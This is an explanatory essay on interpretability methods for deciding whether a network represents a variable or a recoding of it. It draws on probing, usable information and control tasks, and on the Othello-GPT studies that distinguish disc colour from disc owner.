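# How to decide whether a neural network represents a variable or a recoding of it

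## What is claimed when a network is said to represent a variable

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. Its designers choose the layout and the training procedure, and training on examples sets the numbers inside it, of which there are often billions. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what a trained network has learned and how it produces its outputs. Researchers often report that a network represents some variable X, where X is a quantity or property that takes a value on each input, such as the grammatical number of a noun or the colour of a piece on a game board. Such a claim is harder to justify than it looks because other variables always carry exactly the same information as X, and anyone who names X needs a reason for choosing it over them.

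### State, probe and intervention

*Representation in large language models* (Yetman 2025) describes Othello-GPT, a language model that Li and colleagues trained on millions of transcripts of Othello games. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board and flip each other's. The transcripts listed only moves, such as A4, E6 and B3, with no rules and no picture of the board. At its best, the network produced a legal next move 99.99% of the time. The team then retrained it on data that lacked a quarter of the possible games, and it still reached 99.98% on the full range of games. Memorising games could hardly produce that result, so a natural guess is that the network keeps track of the board.

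To test the guess, a researcher can give the network a list of moves, stop the computation at a chosen layer, and record the numbers there, which are the network's state at that layer. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding (2023) built a framework for judging claims about what such states represent. Harding splits the network at the chosen layer into an upstream part, which turns the input into the state, and a downstream part, which turns the state into the output. In this simple picture, the later layers have no other access to the input, so they depend on the state for whatever they get right about the board.

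A probe is a small model that a researcher trains to predict a variable from the state. For Othello, the researcher collects states from many games, labels each with the colour of the disc on a given square, trains the probe on some of the games and tests it on the rest. If the probe does well, the state carries information about that colour in a form the probe can extract. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, date the heyday of this work to 2016–2019, when researchers compiled a rich catalogue of information that networks contain. They add that researchers have to think carefully about what they can conclude from the presence of information. The researcher built the probe, and the network's later layers may not extract the colour at all. In this report, a reader is anything that extracts a variable from a state, whether a researcher's probe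 or the later layers themselves.

An intervention is a deliberate change to the state, made to see how the output changes. In the Othello case, a researcher could alter the state until the probe's output for a square flips from black to white, run the remaining layers, and check whether the network now predicts the moves that would be legal on the altered board. If such changes shift the behaviour consistently, Barez and colleagues count that as evidence of causal influence, but not as an explanation of the mechanism, because a single intervention can disturb several things at once.

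### Recodings

Suppose a probe reads a temperature in degrees Celsius from some state. We can compute Fahrenheit from Celsius, F = 1.8C + 32, and Celsius from Fahrenheit, C = (F − 32)/1.8, so each is a recoding of the other. In general, a recoding of X is any variable f(X) where f is invertible, meaning that it never sends two values of X to the same result. "Below freezing" is a function of temperature but not a recoding of it, because −1°C and −30°C give the same result.

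If the probe is linear, it computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the state and adds a constant:

C ≈ w·h + b

Here h is the state, w the list of weights and b the constant. Multiply everything by 1.8, add 32, and the result is a probe for Fahrenheit:

F ≈ (1.8w)·h + (1.8b + 32)

If a linear probe reads temperature in Celsius from a network's state, converting its output to Fahrenheit gives another linear probe, with the same errors in a different unit. A researcher who has found Celsius in the state has therefore also found Fahrenheit, without another experiment. Few people would want to report that a network represents Celsius and not Fahrenheit.

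A positive number N and its logarithm are a harder case. The logarithm is also a recoding, since raising ten to the power of the base-ten logarithm gives N back, but it changes the spacing. The steps from 10 to 20 and from 1,000 to 1,010 are equal in N, while in the logarithm the first is about 0.30 and the second about 0.004. The probe trick also fails, because the logarithm of a weighted sum is not in general a weighted sum. A report that a network represents the logarithm of a number therefore seems to contain information about the network, unlike a report that it represents Fahrenheit.

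On what grounds, then, can one say that a state represents X and not f(X)?

Machine-learning researchers often call any intermediate state of a network a representation, whatever its properties. This usage doesn't imply that the network represents a particular variable, so the question of whether it represents the variable or a recoding doesn't arise. Harding uses a stronger sense, which philosophers of cognitive science use to explain behaviour. It supports claims of the form "if the system had not represented this property, it would have failed the task". Such an explanation refers to a specific variable, so every recoding of that variable is an alternative candidate for what the system represents.

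### What the state stands for and how it is written

Whether a network represents a variable can be a question about the vehicle of a representation or about its content, and the two are easy to confuse. Philosophers use "vehicle" for the physical or numerical state that does the representing, and "content" for the condition in the input or the world that the state stands for. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that interpretability researchers use the word "feature" both for vehicles, such as a neuron or a direction in the space of states, and for properties of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. They argue that what a network represents and which parts of it do the representing are separate research questions, and that using one word for both obscures the difference.

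The distinction between content and format matters a great deal for recodings, because "X or f(X)?" can be a question about either. It can be about whether the state stands for a number or for its logarithm, which is a matter of content, or about how the value is laid out in the vehicle, which is a matter of format. If the state moves the same distance along some direction every time the number grows tenfold, the format is logarithmic. That is a sound empirical result, but it doesn't establish that the content is a logarithm. The marks on a slide rule sit at distances proportional to logarithms, yet the mark labelled 2 stands for the number two. Conversely, a printed table of logarithms uses ordinary decimal numerals to represent logarithms.

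Examining a single state also cannot settle its content. A state at 3 along the direction just described stands for 3 under one decoding scheme and for 1,000 under another. Harding notes that an individual message is informative only relative to a scheme for decoding it, so she treats the whole pattern of states across a task's inputs as the primary vehicle.

The right scheme depends on what makes a representation stand for cats rather than dogs, or for cats rather than cat-shaped things. Philosophers call an account of this a theory of content. Williams and colleagues list some things that might determine the content of a network's state: its relation to inputs, to outputs, to training examples, or to other states. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) defends the view that causal role captures content in at least some cases. On this view, one writes down a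 simplified causal model of the computation, matches its variables to parts of the network, and assigns each part the content of the variable it matches. This rules out many wild interpretations, but recodings are harder to rule out, because any model with a variable for a number has a counterpart that uses the number's logarithm and changes the neighbouring steps to compensate. One would still have to explain why one of these models suits the network better.

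### Harding's three criteria

Harding does not try to supply a theory of content. She takes conditions on representation that philosophers of cognitive science widely endorse and turns them into tests for language models. On her proposal, a network's states represent a property if three criteria hold:

- Information: the states, taken across the inputs of a task, bear information about the property.
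- Use: the network uses that information to perform the task.
- Misrepresentation: a state could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property on some input.

She calls the criteria "building blocks" for a theory of representation but declines to call them necessary and sufficient conditions, since different philosophical accounts will fill them in differently. (In a footnote, she allows working researchers to treat them as crudely necessary and sufficient in a wide range of experiments.) She also concedes that they give little guidance on how to fix determinate content, which makes it hard to use them to tell a variable from its recodings. States that bear information about a number also bear information about its logarithm. If the later layers use the information about one, it is unclear what it would mean for them not to use the information about the other. And a state that is wrong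 about the number is wrong about the logarithm on the same input. Her working versions of the criteria, which rely on probes and interventions, add assumptions that may distinguish the number from its logarithm in some of these respects, but the bare criteria do not.

Yetman proposes a rival list of four conditions that he takes to be jointly sufficient: the state carries information about a feature; the system can exploit that information; exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature; and the state plays a mechanistic role in that behaviour. He leaves out misrepresentation, arguing that success and failure depend on the procedure as much as on the representation. For example, a driver who consistently holds a map of Toronto the wrong way round will get lost even if the map is accurate.

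His conditions exclude correlations that have no bearing on behaviour. The map carries information about which ink the printing factory had in stock, but the driver does nothing related to ink, so for the driver the map does not represent ink. The conditions do not exclude a recoding, however, because behaviour related to a number is also related to its logarithm.

### Three levels of representation

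Some disputes about what a network represents arise because people mean different things by "represent". *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, sorts the existing notions of representation into three levels.

The most permissive level treats representation as information. Any internal state that depends statistically on something, and not just by chance, represents it, so a person's heart rate represents how excited they are. This definition suits a computer scientist who wants to study the mathematical properties of a hidden layer without first arguing about philosophy. But it doesn't single out one thing that a state represents. Certain cells in the visual cortex respond to a bright patch beside a dark one, and by this standard they represent an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects and a scrap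 of texture. Likewise, a state that represents a number also represents its logarithm, so the question of which one it represents doesn't arise.

At the next level, representation as usable, the information has to be relevant to the system's goals, in a format from which a plausible reader could extract it, or both. Baker and colleagues stress that information can meet one of these conditions without the other. The retina's output contains information about which object a person is looking at, which is useful for many tasks, but a simple reader can decode it only after further processing. Conversely, a rat in a maze may have an easily decoded record of wall texture that doesn't help it find the food.

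A linear reader might recover a number's logarithm accurately but the number itself badly. Concluding that the network represents the logarithm rather than the number would then depend on the researcher's prior assumption about what the reader can do.

Representation as used requires a causal effect on later processing or behaviour, but establishing that effect often does not settle what a state represents. The review gives the example of the frog's optic tectum, a visual area of the brain. Biologists have known for decades that it responds to moving dark spots and mediates the frog's capture of prey. Although this causal role is about as well established as anyone could ask, they still argue over whether the content is closer to "frog food" or to "small moving objects", and the format is also unsettled.

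Baker and colleagues do not rank the levels, and they deny that each is just a stricter version of the one before. An engineer who builds a brain–computer interface needs signals that a decoder can read, whether or not the brain uses them. A biologist explaining how a frog catches a worm needs to know which signals cause the behavior. In an informal poll that Baker and colleagues ran at a 2024 conference, some attendees said they think about representations in terms of use but publish claims about usability, or think in terms of usability and publish claims about information. Nobody reported the reverse. So when two papers disagree about whether a network represents a logarithm, it is worth checking whether they use "represents" in the same sense before looking for an error in either.

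### The order of the checks

Once a claim specifies a level and whether it concerns content or format, an investigator testing it against a recoding should first ask whether any input could make the two candidate variables differ. If they merely happen to agree on the inputs tested, the investigator can distinguish them by testing inputs on which they differ, without philosophical argument. The investigator should next examine what information the state contains and which reader to use to extract it, which also shows where in the network to look. Interventions at that place can then test whether the later layers use what the reader found.

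Two candidates are tied on a test when it returns the same verdict on both. To try to break the tie, the investigator can look at the operations that later layers apply to the state, such as adding or comparing, and then at the network's mistakes, since what counts as a mistake may depend on which variable the state stands for. If the candidates are still tied, two questions remain. The philosophical one is whether there is any further fact about which candidate the network represents, and the practical one is how to word the claim in the meantime.

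## Checking whether the two candidate variables ever come apart

The first check is whether any two inputs in a set have the same value of X but different values of the rival variable, Y, or the reverse. This requires the values of X and Y on each input, but does not involve the network. Whether such pairs exist, and which inputs they contain, determines what kind of evidence could favour X over Y.

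### Three ways the variables can be related

When one variable is an exact recoding of another, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit or a positive number and its logarithm, each determines the other on every possible input. No input can separate them, so collecting more data won't help. Any evidence that the network represents one rather than the other has to come from how it lays out and processes the value.

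A conditional recoding holds only while a third variable is fixed. On a given day, the price of a car in euros determines its price in dollars, and vice versa. Over a year the exchange rate changes, so one euro price corresponds to many dollar prices. To distinguish the two prices, an investigator needs inputs from days with different exchange rates.

Two variables coincide on the data if they agree on the inputs tested but could differ on others. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) gives an example using statements that one number is larger than another. A classifier trained only on the wording of these statements, without a language model, told the true ones from the false ones with 99% accuracy. Truth therefore nearly coincides with some feature of the wording in that data set, perhaps the size of the first number, since a statement that starts with a big number and continues "is larger than"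 will usually be true. The same classifier had 0% accuracy on statements that one number is smaller than another. If a probe has been tested only on the first set and scores well, it could be detecting either truth or the wording, and finding out which requires testing it on inputs from outside that set.

In her philosophical definition of representation, Harding defines a task partly by a finite set of inputs. If two variables agree on all of those inputs, the network's states carry the same information about both. A claim that meets her information criterion on one set of inputs may need rewording on a larger set where the variables differ.

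### Estimating what each variable leaves open

The standard measure here is conditional entropy. H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X, in bits, that remains on average once the value of Y is known:

H(X|Y) = −Σ p(x, y) log₂ p(x|y)

The sum runs over all pairs of values that occur, p(x, y) is the fraction of inputs that have that pair, and p(x|y) is the fraction of inputs with Y = y that also have X = x. If H(X|Y) is zero, the value of Y determines the value of X on every input in the data. An investigator should also compute H(Y|X), because X can determine Y without Y determining X, as when X is the temperature and Y is whether it is below freezing.

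The check has three steps:

1. Estimate both conditional entropies on all the data pooled together.
2. Pick third variables that might link the pair, such as the date, the speaker or whose turn it is. Hold each one fixed at one value at a time and estimate both entropies again.
3. If both are zero on the pooled data, look for a possible input outside the data on which the pair would differ.

If both entropies are zero within each group but not in the pool, the pair is a conditional recoding. If both are zero in the pool and the investigator can describe an input that would separate the two variables, the pair is a coincidence on the data. If a definition or a proof rules out any such input, the pair is an exact recoding. Deciding whether such an input is possible takes knowledge of the subject, because no statistic computed on a data set can establish what happens outside it. In particular,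 a conditional recoding looks exact if the third variable never varies in the data.

Small samples can also make the estimate of H(X|Y) falsely zero. Suppose Y is a temperature recorded to ten decimal places, and every input has a different value. Each value of Y then occurs with only one value of X, so the formula gives H(X|Y) = 0 even if X is a coin toss. A simple safeguard is to group nearby values of Y, learn the mapping from Y to X on half the inputs, and check whether it predicts X on the other half.

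### A disc's colour and its owner

Take one occupied square on an Othello board. Let C be the disc's colour (0 for black, 1 for white), T the player to move (0 for black, 1 for white), and M the disc's owner relative to that player (0 for "mine", 1 for "theirs"). Then M = C XOR T, where XOR gives 0 if its two inputs are the same and 1 if they differ. Suppose that both colours are equally common, both players are equally often to move, and colour is independent of turn. The four combinations are then equally frequent:

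| Disc | To move | C | T | M | Share of positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | 0 | 0 | 0 (mine) | 1/4 |
| White | Black | 1 | 0 | 1 (theirs) | 1/4 |
| Black | White | 0 | 1 | 1 (theirs) | 1/4 |
| White | White | 1 | 1 | 0 (mine) | 1/4 |

When black is to move, colour has one bit of uncertainty, H(C) = 1. The owner determines the colour, so H(C|M) = 0, and the two variables share H(C) − H(C|M) = 1 bit of information. When white is to move, "mine" means white instead of black, but the owner still determines the colour, so the variables again share 1 bit.

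When the two groups are pooled, half of the discs labelled "mine" are black and half are white, and the same is true of those labelled "theirs". H(C|M) is therefore 1 bit and the shared information is 0, so the two variables are statistically independent in the pooled data even though they are interchangeable within each group.

Real data can fall anywhere in between. If black were to move in 90% of the positions, owner and colour would share about 0.53 bits, and a probe trained on one would look like a mediocre probe for the other. An intermediate value like that is a reason to look for a third variable whose values are unevenly distributed, such as which player is to move.

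Although neither C nor M alone determines the other, the pair (C, T) is an exact recoding of the pair (M, T), because the turn and either of the other two variables determine the third. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* gives an example of the same form. It replaces one variable in a small logic circuit with the XNOR of that variable and another (XNOR is XOR with the answer reversed). The step is reversible, so the result is a second causal model of the same system, with different variables. In Othello, a state that carries owner and turn therefore also carries colour, and a sufficiently flexible probe will find it.

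### The Othello-GPT studies

This can matter a lot in practice, as it did for Othello-GPT, a network trained only on lists of moves. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained their main network, which had eight layers and 512 numbers in each state, on 20 million games of random legal moves. They started with the obvious labels, training probes for each layer to classify every square as empty, black or white.

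The error rate of linear probes never fell below 20.4%, compared with 26.7% on an untrained network with random weights. The team then tried a non-linear probe, a small network with one hidden layer, and its error rate fell to 1.7% at the trained network's seventh layer. On the untrained network, the non-linear probe got about a quarter of the squares wrong, which suggests that it was not simply working out the board from the moves by itself. Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

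They backed this up by flipping discs in the network's internal state, using the non-linear probe to guide the edit in small steps. They repeated the edit in each later layer so that the network could not restore the original board. If the altered board had n legal moves, they took the network's top n predictions and counted as errors any illegal moves included and any legal moves left out. On 1,000 positions that can arise in play, the network averaged 0.12 errors with the edit and 2.68 without it. On another 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, it averaged 0.06 with the edit and 2.59 without it. Together, the probe's accuracy and the clear causal effect seemed to be strong evidence that the network represented discs as black or white.

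In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, the write-up of a weekend project, Nanda describes noticing neurons that fired on every other move. One of them seemed to detect white on D1 and black on E2 when the move number was odd, and black on D1 and white on E2 when it was even. So he trained one linear probe on odd moves, when black is to play, and another on even moves. Both were close to perfect, and their directions were nearly the negatives of each other. Nanda reports that Chris Olah, another interpretability researcher, had predicted that the original probe was doing computation on top of a linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, one of Li's co-authors, had thought that the representation was truly non-linear.

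In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) then ran the full comparison on Li's network. They trained single linear probes on all moves together but labelled the squares "mine", "yours" and "empty". Accuracy rose from 90.9% at the first layer they probed to 99.6% near the end of the network. The table gives the best accuracies from their study, Li's study, and Garg's later re-run on the same released network.

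| Probe and labels | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues | Garg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 79.6% | 75.0% | 74.5% |
| Non-linear, black/white/empty | 98.3% | 98.7% | 89.2% |
| Linear, mine/theirs/empty | not tested | 99.6% | 98.6% |

The figures for the linear black/white probe differ by about five points between Li's study and the other two, but the ranking is the same in all three. Garg's non-linear probe is weaker, probably because it was trained on only about 4,700 positions per square.

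Nanda and colleagues also found that they could intervene more simply by adding the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction to the state at every layer, instead of adjusting the state step by step. Flipping a disc this way left 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 without an intervention, and erasing a disc left 0.02, compared with 2.73.

Li's and Nanda's interventions support owner and colour equally. Each test flips a disc in a position where the turn is fixed, so changing the disc's colour also changes its owner, and the legal moves on the altered board are the same under both descriptions. Linear probes on pooled moves do separate the two variables, because only the owner labels work. The network's attention heads, which copy information from earlier moves, add some support: several of them attend only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's, switching between odd and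 even positions as the turn changes.

### Why a linear reader cannot find the colour

Suppose the state contains one number m for the owner, +1 for mine and −1 for theirs, and another number t for the turn, +1 for black and −1 for white. The colour is then their product, c = m × t, with +1 for black and −1 for white. A linear reader computes a score

s = a·m + b·t + k

and reports black if s is positive and white if it is negative. The disc is black when m and t are both +1 and when they are both −1, so s has to be positive in both cases. Add the two scores and the terms in a and b cancel, leaving 2k, so k must be positive. The disc is white in the two cases where m and t have opposite signs, so s has to be negative there. Those scores also add up to 2k, so k must be negative. No choice of weights can satisfy both conditions.

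A linear probe can get at most three of the four cases right, and normal training won't find even that solution. When the four cases are equally common, colour isn't correlated with m or t alone, so the cross-entropy loss that these probes minimise is lowest when both weights are zero and the probe performs at chance.

The measured accuracies fit this account well. About 47% of the squares in the data are empty, judging from the 52.95% error rate that Li and colleagues report for always answering "empty". A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed black or white at random for the rest would score about 73.5%. The linear black/white probes of Nanda and colleagues and of Garg scored 75.0% and 74.5%. The account also explains the separate probes for odd and even moves. With the turn fixed, c equals m for one player and −m for the other, so a linear probe can extract it.

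A non-linear probe can multiply m by t. Nanda speculates that Li's probe did this, extracting the owner and the turn and combining them. If so, its 98.3% accuracy was evidence that the network had information about colour, but a poor guide to the format of that information. One reason to give a linear reader special weight is that each layer of the network begins with weighted sums. Whether there are other reasons is a question about choosing readers.

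The task also gives us reason to expect a network to favour owner over colour. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), which found the same jump in accuracy with relative labels, points out that the legality of a move depends only on which discs belong to the player and which to the opponent. Swapping every disc's colour and the player to move leaves the legal moves unchanged, so with owner labels one rule covers both players. This seems obvious in hindsight, and Nanda and colleagues took the episode as a warning against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network.

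### What later work has added

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained new networks on Othello and on variants with different rules, and linear probes recovered "mine", "yours" and "empty" in each network. The finding therefore doesn't depend on the particular network Li's team released.

Garg compared the old probe scores with a baseline that doesn't require working out which discs have flipped. He gave classifiers a summary of the game that recorded who had placed a disc on each square and when, but ignored flips. They reached about 80% accuracy, higher than the linear black/white probe's 74.5%. The non-linear black/white probe recovered only 45% of the gap between this baseline and a perfect score, while the linear mine/theirs probe recovered 92%. Garg concludes that the claim of an internal board model "holds most strongly in the relative encoding". His re-run of the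 non-linear probe used little training data, so the 45% is a lower bound, but the difference between the two linear probes is hard to dismiss.

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, question whether separate directions are the right description. An ordinary linear probe for the board has 192 directions, one for each combination of square and label. They trained a probe that learns one vector per square, one vector per label, and a rule for combining them. It matched the linear probes' 99% accuracy with 57.5% of the parameters, and they could recover the 192 directions from it. The linear directions may therefore be projections of a more structured code. But their labels were still relative to the player to move, so the result refines the account of the format and gives no reason to revisit the choice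 between owner and colour.

There is good evidence that the network represents the owner of each disc, but not that it always relies on the whole board to choose a move. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the accepted view, which is that the network updates its model of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. But Nanda and colleagues had already found that from about the middle of the game, the right moves often appear at an earlier layer than the complete board. Editing the network's internal board still changed the predictions in those positions, so they suggested that the network has more than one way of predicting moves.

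### Building inputs that separate the pair

If two variables X and Y coincide on the data, the investigator needs a de-confounded test set, which is one built to break the link between them. To build it, the investigator can list the combinations of values that X and Y could take, find the ones missing from the data, and construct inputs to fill the gaps, with roughly equal numbers of each combination.

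Applying the old probe unchanged to the new inputs shows which variable it had been following. Training a new probe on the balanced set shows whether the state carries information about X that Y does not supply. An investigator may well need both tests, because the state could still carry that information even if the old probe followed Y.

The truth data sets illustrate the difference. Garg compared the wording classifier with probes that Marks and Tegmark had published for two sizes of the language model Llama-2. Probes trained only on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" statements scored 7% on the smaller model and 55% on the larger one. A score of 7% is far worse than guessing, which suggests that the probe relied on a cue that reverses between the two sets. When Marks and Tegmark trained on both sets together, that cue no longer predicted truth. The new probes scored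 97% on both models when tested on statements about Spanish translations, while the wording classifier scored at chance.

Other data sets don't separate the two candidate variables. Chen and colleagues trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a model's state, using conversations in which language models played users of each type. Garg found that the wording alone predicts age with 98% accuracy, the same as the published probe. This doesn't show that the model lacks a representation of the user's age. To test for one, a researcher would need conversations in which age and style vary separately, such as ones where a pensioner writes like a teenager.

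Sometimes the inputs that separate the two variables already exist. Nanda and colleagues assigned "mine" and "yours" by whether the move number was odd or even. In most games, this gives the same labels as assigning them relative to the player to move. The labels differ after a player has no legal move and passes, because the other player then moves twice in a row. Garg notes that the network's input does not mark passes, and that the network's rate of legal predictions drops from 99.94% overall to 98.67% after a pass. Probing the positions after a pass with both sets of labels would show which set the network's state follows there.

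In other cases an investigator has to change the process that generates the data. In one of Chawla and colleagues' Othello variants, a move flips only the outermost two discs of an enclosed row. Since standard Othello flips the whole row, the two games give the same board until someone encloses three or more discs in a line. After that, the same sequence of moves can be legal in both games but lead to different boards. A network trained on a mixture of the two games can then receive inputs for which the board under standard rules differs from the board under the variant.

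If artificial inputs are very unlike anything in training, the network's response to them shows how it generalises, which may differ from how it handled the original inputs. It is best to change as little as possible beyond the link between X and Y, and to check that the network still performs its task.

If no input can separate the two variables, or nobody can build one that the network processes sensibly, the investigator should treat the pair as an exact recoding. In the second case the investigator should state that reason, since somebody else may later find a way. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that computes gravitational force and contains a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. They ask whether the neuron represents distance non-linearly or squared distance linearly, and compare this to the question of black/white and mine/yours. But pooling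 positions with different players to move separates colour from owner, whereas two objects at the same distance always have the same squared distance. No choice of inputs will help with the gravity neuron, so the investigator has to look at the state itself and at what different readers can extract from it.

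## Testing for information and choosing the reader

A state carries as much information about a variable as about any exact recoding of it, unless we limit how a reader may extract that information.

### What a successful probe establishes

To turn her information criterion into a test, Harding uses mutual information, the amount by which knowing the state h reduces uncertainty about a variable X:

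I(X; h) = H(X) − H(X|h)

H(X|h) is hard to calculate for a state made up of thousands of numbers, but a probe gives an upper limit for it. The probe assigns a probability to each possible value of X, and its cross-entropy loss L is the average, over inputs, of −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct value. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, split this loss into two parts:

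L = H(X|h) + D

D measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones on average, and it is never negative. L is therefore at least as large as H(X|h), which gives

I(X; h) ≥ H(X) − L

For example, the colour of a disc that is equally often black and white has an entropy of 1 bit. If a probe predicts the colour on new positions with an average loss of 0.1 bits, the state carries at least 0.9 bits about it. Harding calls a probe successful if its loss on test data is below a chosen threshold, and says that the states bear information about a variable if and only if we can find a successful probe for it. A probe's loss gives only a lower bound on the information, so a failed probe doesn't show that the information is missing. The probe may be too weak or may have seen too few examples.

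### Why mutual information ties every exact recoding

Let Y = f(X), where f is invertible. Y equals f(x) on the same inputs on which X equals x, so the two variables divide the inputs into the same groups under different names. Entropy depends only on the sizes of the groups, so H(Y) = H(X). The same argument applies among the inputs that share a given state h, so H(Y|h) = H(X|h). Subtracting the second equation from the first gives I(Y; h) = I(X; h).

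That proof covers discrete variables. For continuous ones, we can use the data-processing inequality, the theorem that computing on a variable never adds to its information about something else. Applying f to X can't increase this information, and neither can applying the inverse of f to f(X), so X and f(X) must have the same amount.

The theorem also applies to invertible functions of the state. Pimentel and colleagues used it to show that if BERT, an early language model, never gives two sentences the same states, its states contain exactly as much information about grammar as the raw text does. Mutual information therefore can't show what BERT has done to the text, let alone which of two recodings it uses.

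Restricting Harding's test to linear probes, a constraint she considers, doesn't break the tie between X and its recoding f(X), because she defines the test for a finite set of labels. Renaming the outputs of any probe for X gives a probe for f(X) with the same weights and the same loss. To separate a number from its logarithm, a probe has to predict a quantity and be trained with a loss that grows with the error.

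### Usable information

Suppose we intercept an enemy's encrypted messages. Someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, so in terms of mutual information they reveal a great deal about the enemy's plans. In practice they may tell us nothing. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use this example to motivate a measure that depends on who is reading. They specify a set V of permitted readers, and define the remaining uncertainty as the lowest average loss that any reader in V can reach:

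H_V(X|h) = lowest average of −log r(X|h), over all readers r in V

Here r(X|h) is the probability that reader r gives to the correct value of X after seeing the state. H_V(X) is the same quantity for readers that don't see the state. Usable information is the difference:

I_V(h → X) = H_V(X) − H_V(X|h)

Usable information equals ordinary mutual information when V contains every possible reader. With a smaller V, the usable information about X and about f(X) can differ. Computation can also increase usable information. For example, decrypting a message adds no mutual information, but it makes the contents available to a reader who couldn't decrypt it. BERT's layers can similarly make grammar easier to extract without adding any information about it. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies the measure to neural networks and notes that a highly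 non-linear code can hold a lot of information about a variable, with little of it usable.

Suppose each reader is linear, meaning that it predicts a quantity as a weighted sum of the numbers in the state plus a constant, and treats its errors as normally distributed with a fixed spread. Xu and colleagues prove that, for a suitable choice of that spread, the usable information equals R² times the variance of the quantity, where R² is the share of the variance that the best linear prediction explains. The variance depends on the units, so a state holds 3.24 times as much usable information about a temperature in Fahrenheit as about the same temperature in Celsius. R² is the same in both units, which makes R² alone the better measure for comparing such recodings.

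### A worked example

Suppose x takes the values 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 equally often, and the state is a single number, s = log₂ x. Each value of s corresponds to one value of x, so the state carries log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits about x and the same amount about log₂ x.

A linear reader predicts a·s + b. With a = 1 and b = 0 it gets log₂ x exactly right. For x it can only fit the best straight line. The variance of s is 2, the variance of x is 29.76, and their covariance is 7.2, so

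R² = 7.2² / (2 × 29.76) ≈ 0.87

The best linear fit to x is 3.6s − 1, which predicts −1, 2.6, 6.2, 9.8 and 13.4 where the true values are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. So the linear reader explains all of the variance of log₂ x but only about 87% of the variance of x.

As with Celsius and Fahrenheit, the linear reader leaves x and 3x + 2 tied, with a fit of 87% for both. A reader that can also raise 2 to the power s recovers x exactly, which restores the tie between x and its logarithm. And if a reader has to exponentiate first and then fit a line, the ranking reverses:

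| What the linear fit can use | log₂ x | x | 3x + 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | 100% | 87% | 87% |
| 2ˢ | 87% | 100% | 100% |
| s and 2ˢ | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The size of the gap depends on the range of inputs. With ten powers of two, from 1 to 512, the linear reader of s explains only 64% of the variance of x. When x runs through the whole numbers from 10 to 20, the reader explains 99%, and an investigator with slightly noisy data would see no difference between x and its logarithm. Inputs that span several orders of magnitude are best for comparing the two.

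The term "linear probe" can also mislead here because it covers both linear regression and linear classifiers, and only the regression distinguishes x from its logarithm, s = log₂ x. A linear classifier gives each possible value its own score and picks the highest. If the score for the value 2ᵏ is 2ks − k², the correct value always scores highest, so the classifier identifies x perfectly from s.

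### Limiting what a probe can learn

If a flexible probe scores well, the state may hold the variable in an accessible form, or the probe may have learned to work it out. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tried to distinguish these cases. They trained probes on states from ELMo, another early language model, to predict each word's part of speech from 45 possible tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. Knowing grammar doesn't help with this task, so a probe has to memorise the tags. They defined selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus its accuracy on the control task.

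A linear probe got 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, so its selectivity was 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer got 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the second probe's 0.1-point gain in accuracy may come from its greater capacity to memorise. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered its accuracy by 0.1 points.

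Researchers still use the method. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports probes that predict whether transplanting a state from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed. Transplants succeed more often when the state comes from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One of the controls therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 main probes outperform this control.

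Barez and colleagues treat high selectivity as a sign that the state genuinely encodes the property. Low selectivity is harder to interpret. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a probe that works by prompting the language model. The probe gets 74.48% on the control task, so its selectivity is poor, although it was the most selective probe in another of the paper's tests. The paper's explanation is that a state can contain the information needed for the control task even when the tags are random, because the tags depend on the word and a state usually carries information about which word it came from.

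*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. In the paper's setup, Alice has the states and their labels, Bob has only the states, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. She sends a small first batch without compression. They both train the same probe on that batch, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next, larger batch. They repeat this until she has sent all the labels. The total number of bits is small if the probe can learn the labels from few examples. In another version of the method, Alice also sends the probe's weights, and the bits used to send them count toward the total.

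On ELMo's first layer, a probe with two hidden layers reached 97.5% accuracy on the real tags and 91.9% on the random ones, but the code lengths were 96 and 515 kilobits. At the layer below, which represents each word without its context, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, at 96.3% against 93.7%, but the code for the real tags was still much shorter, at 173 kilobits against 302. I think description length is more informative than accuracy for this purpose.

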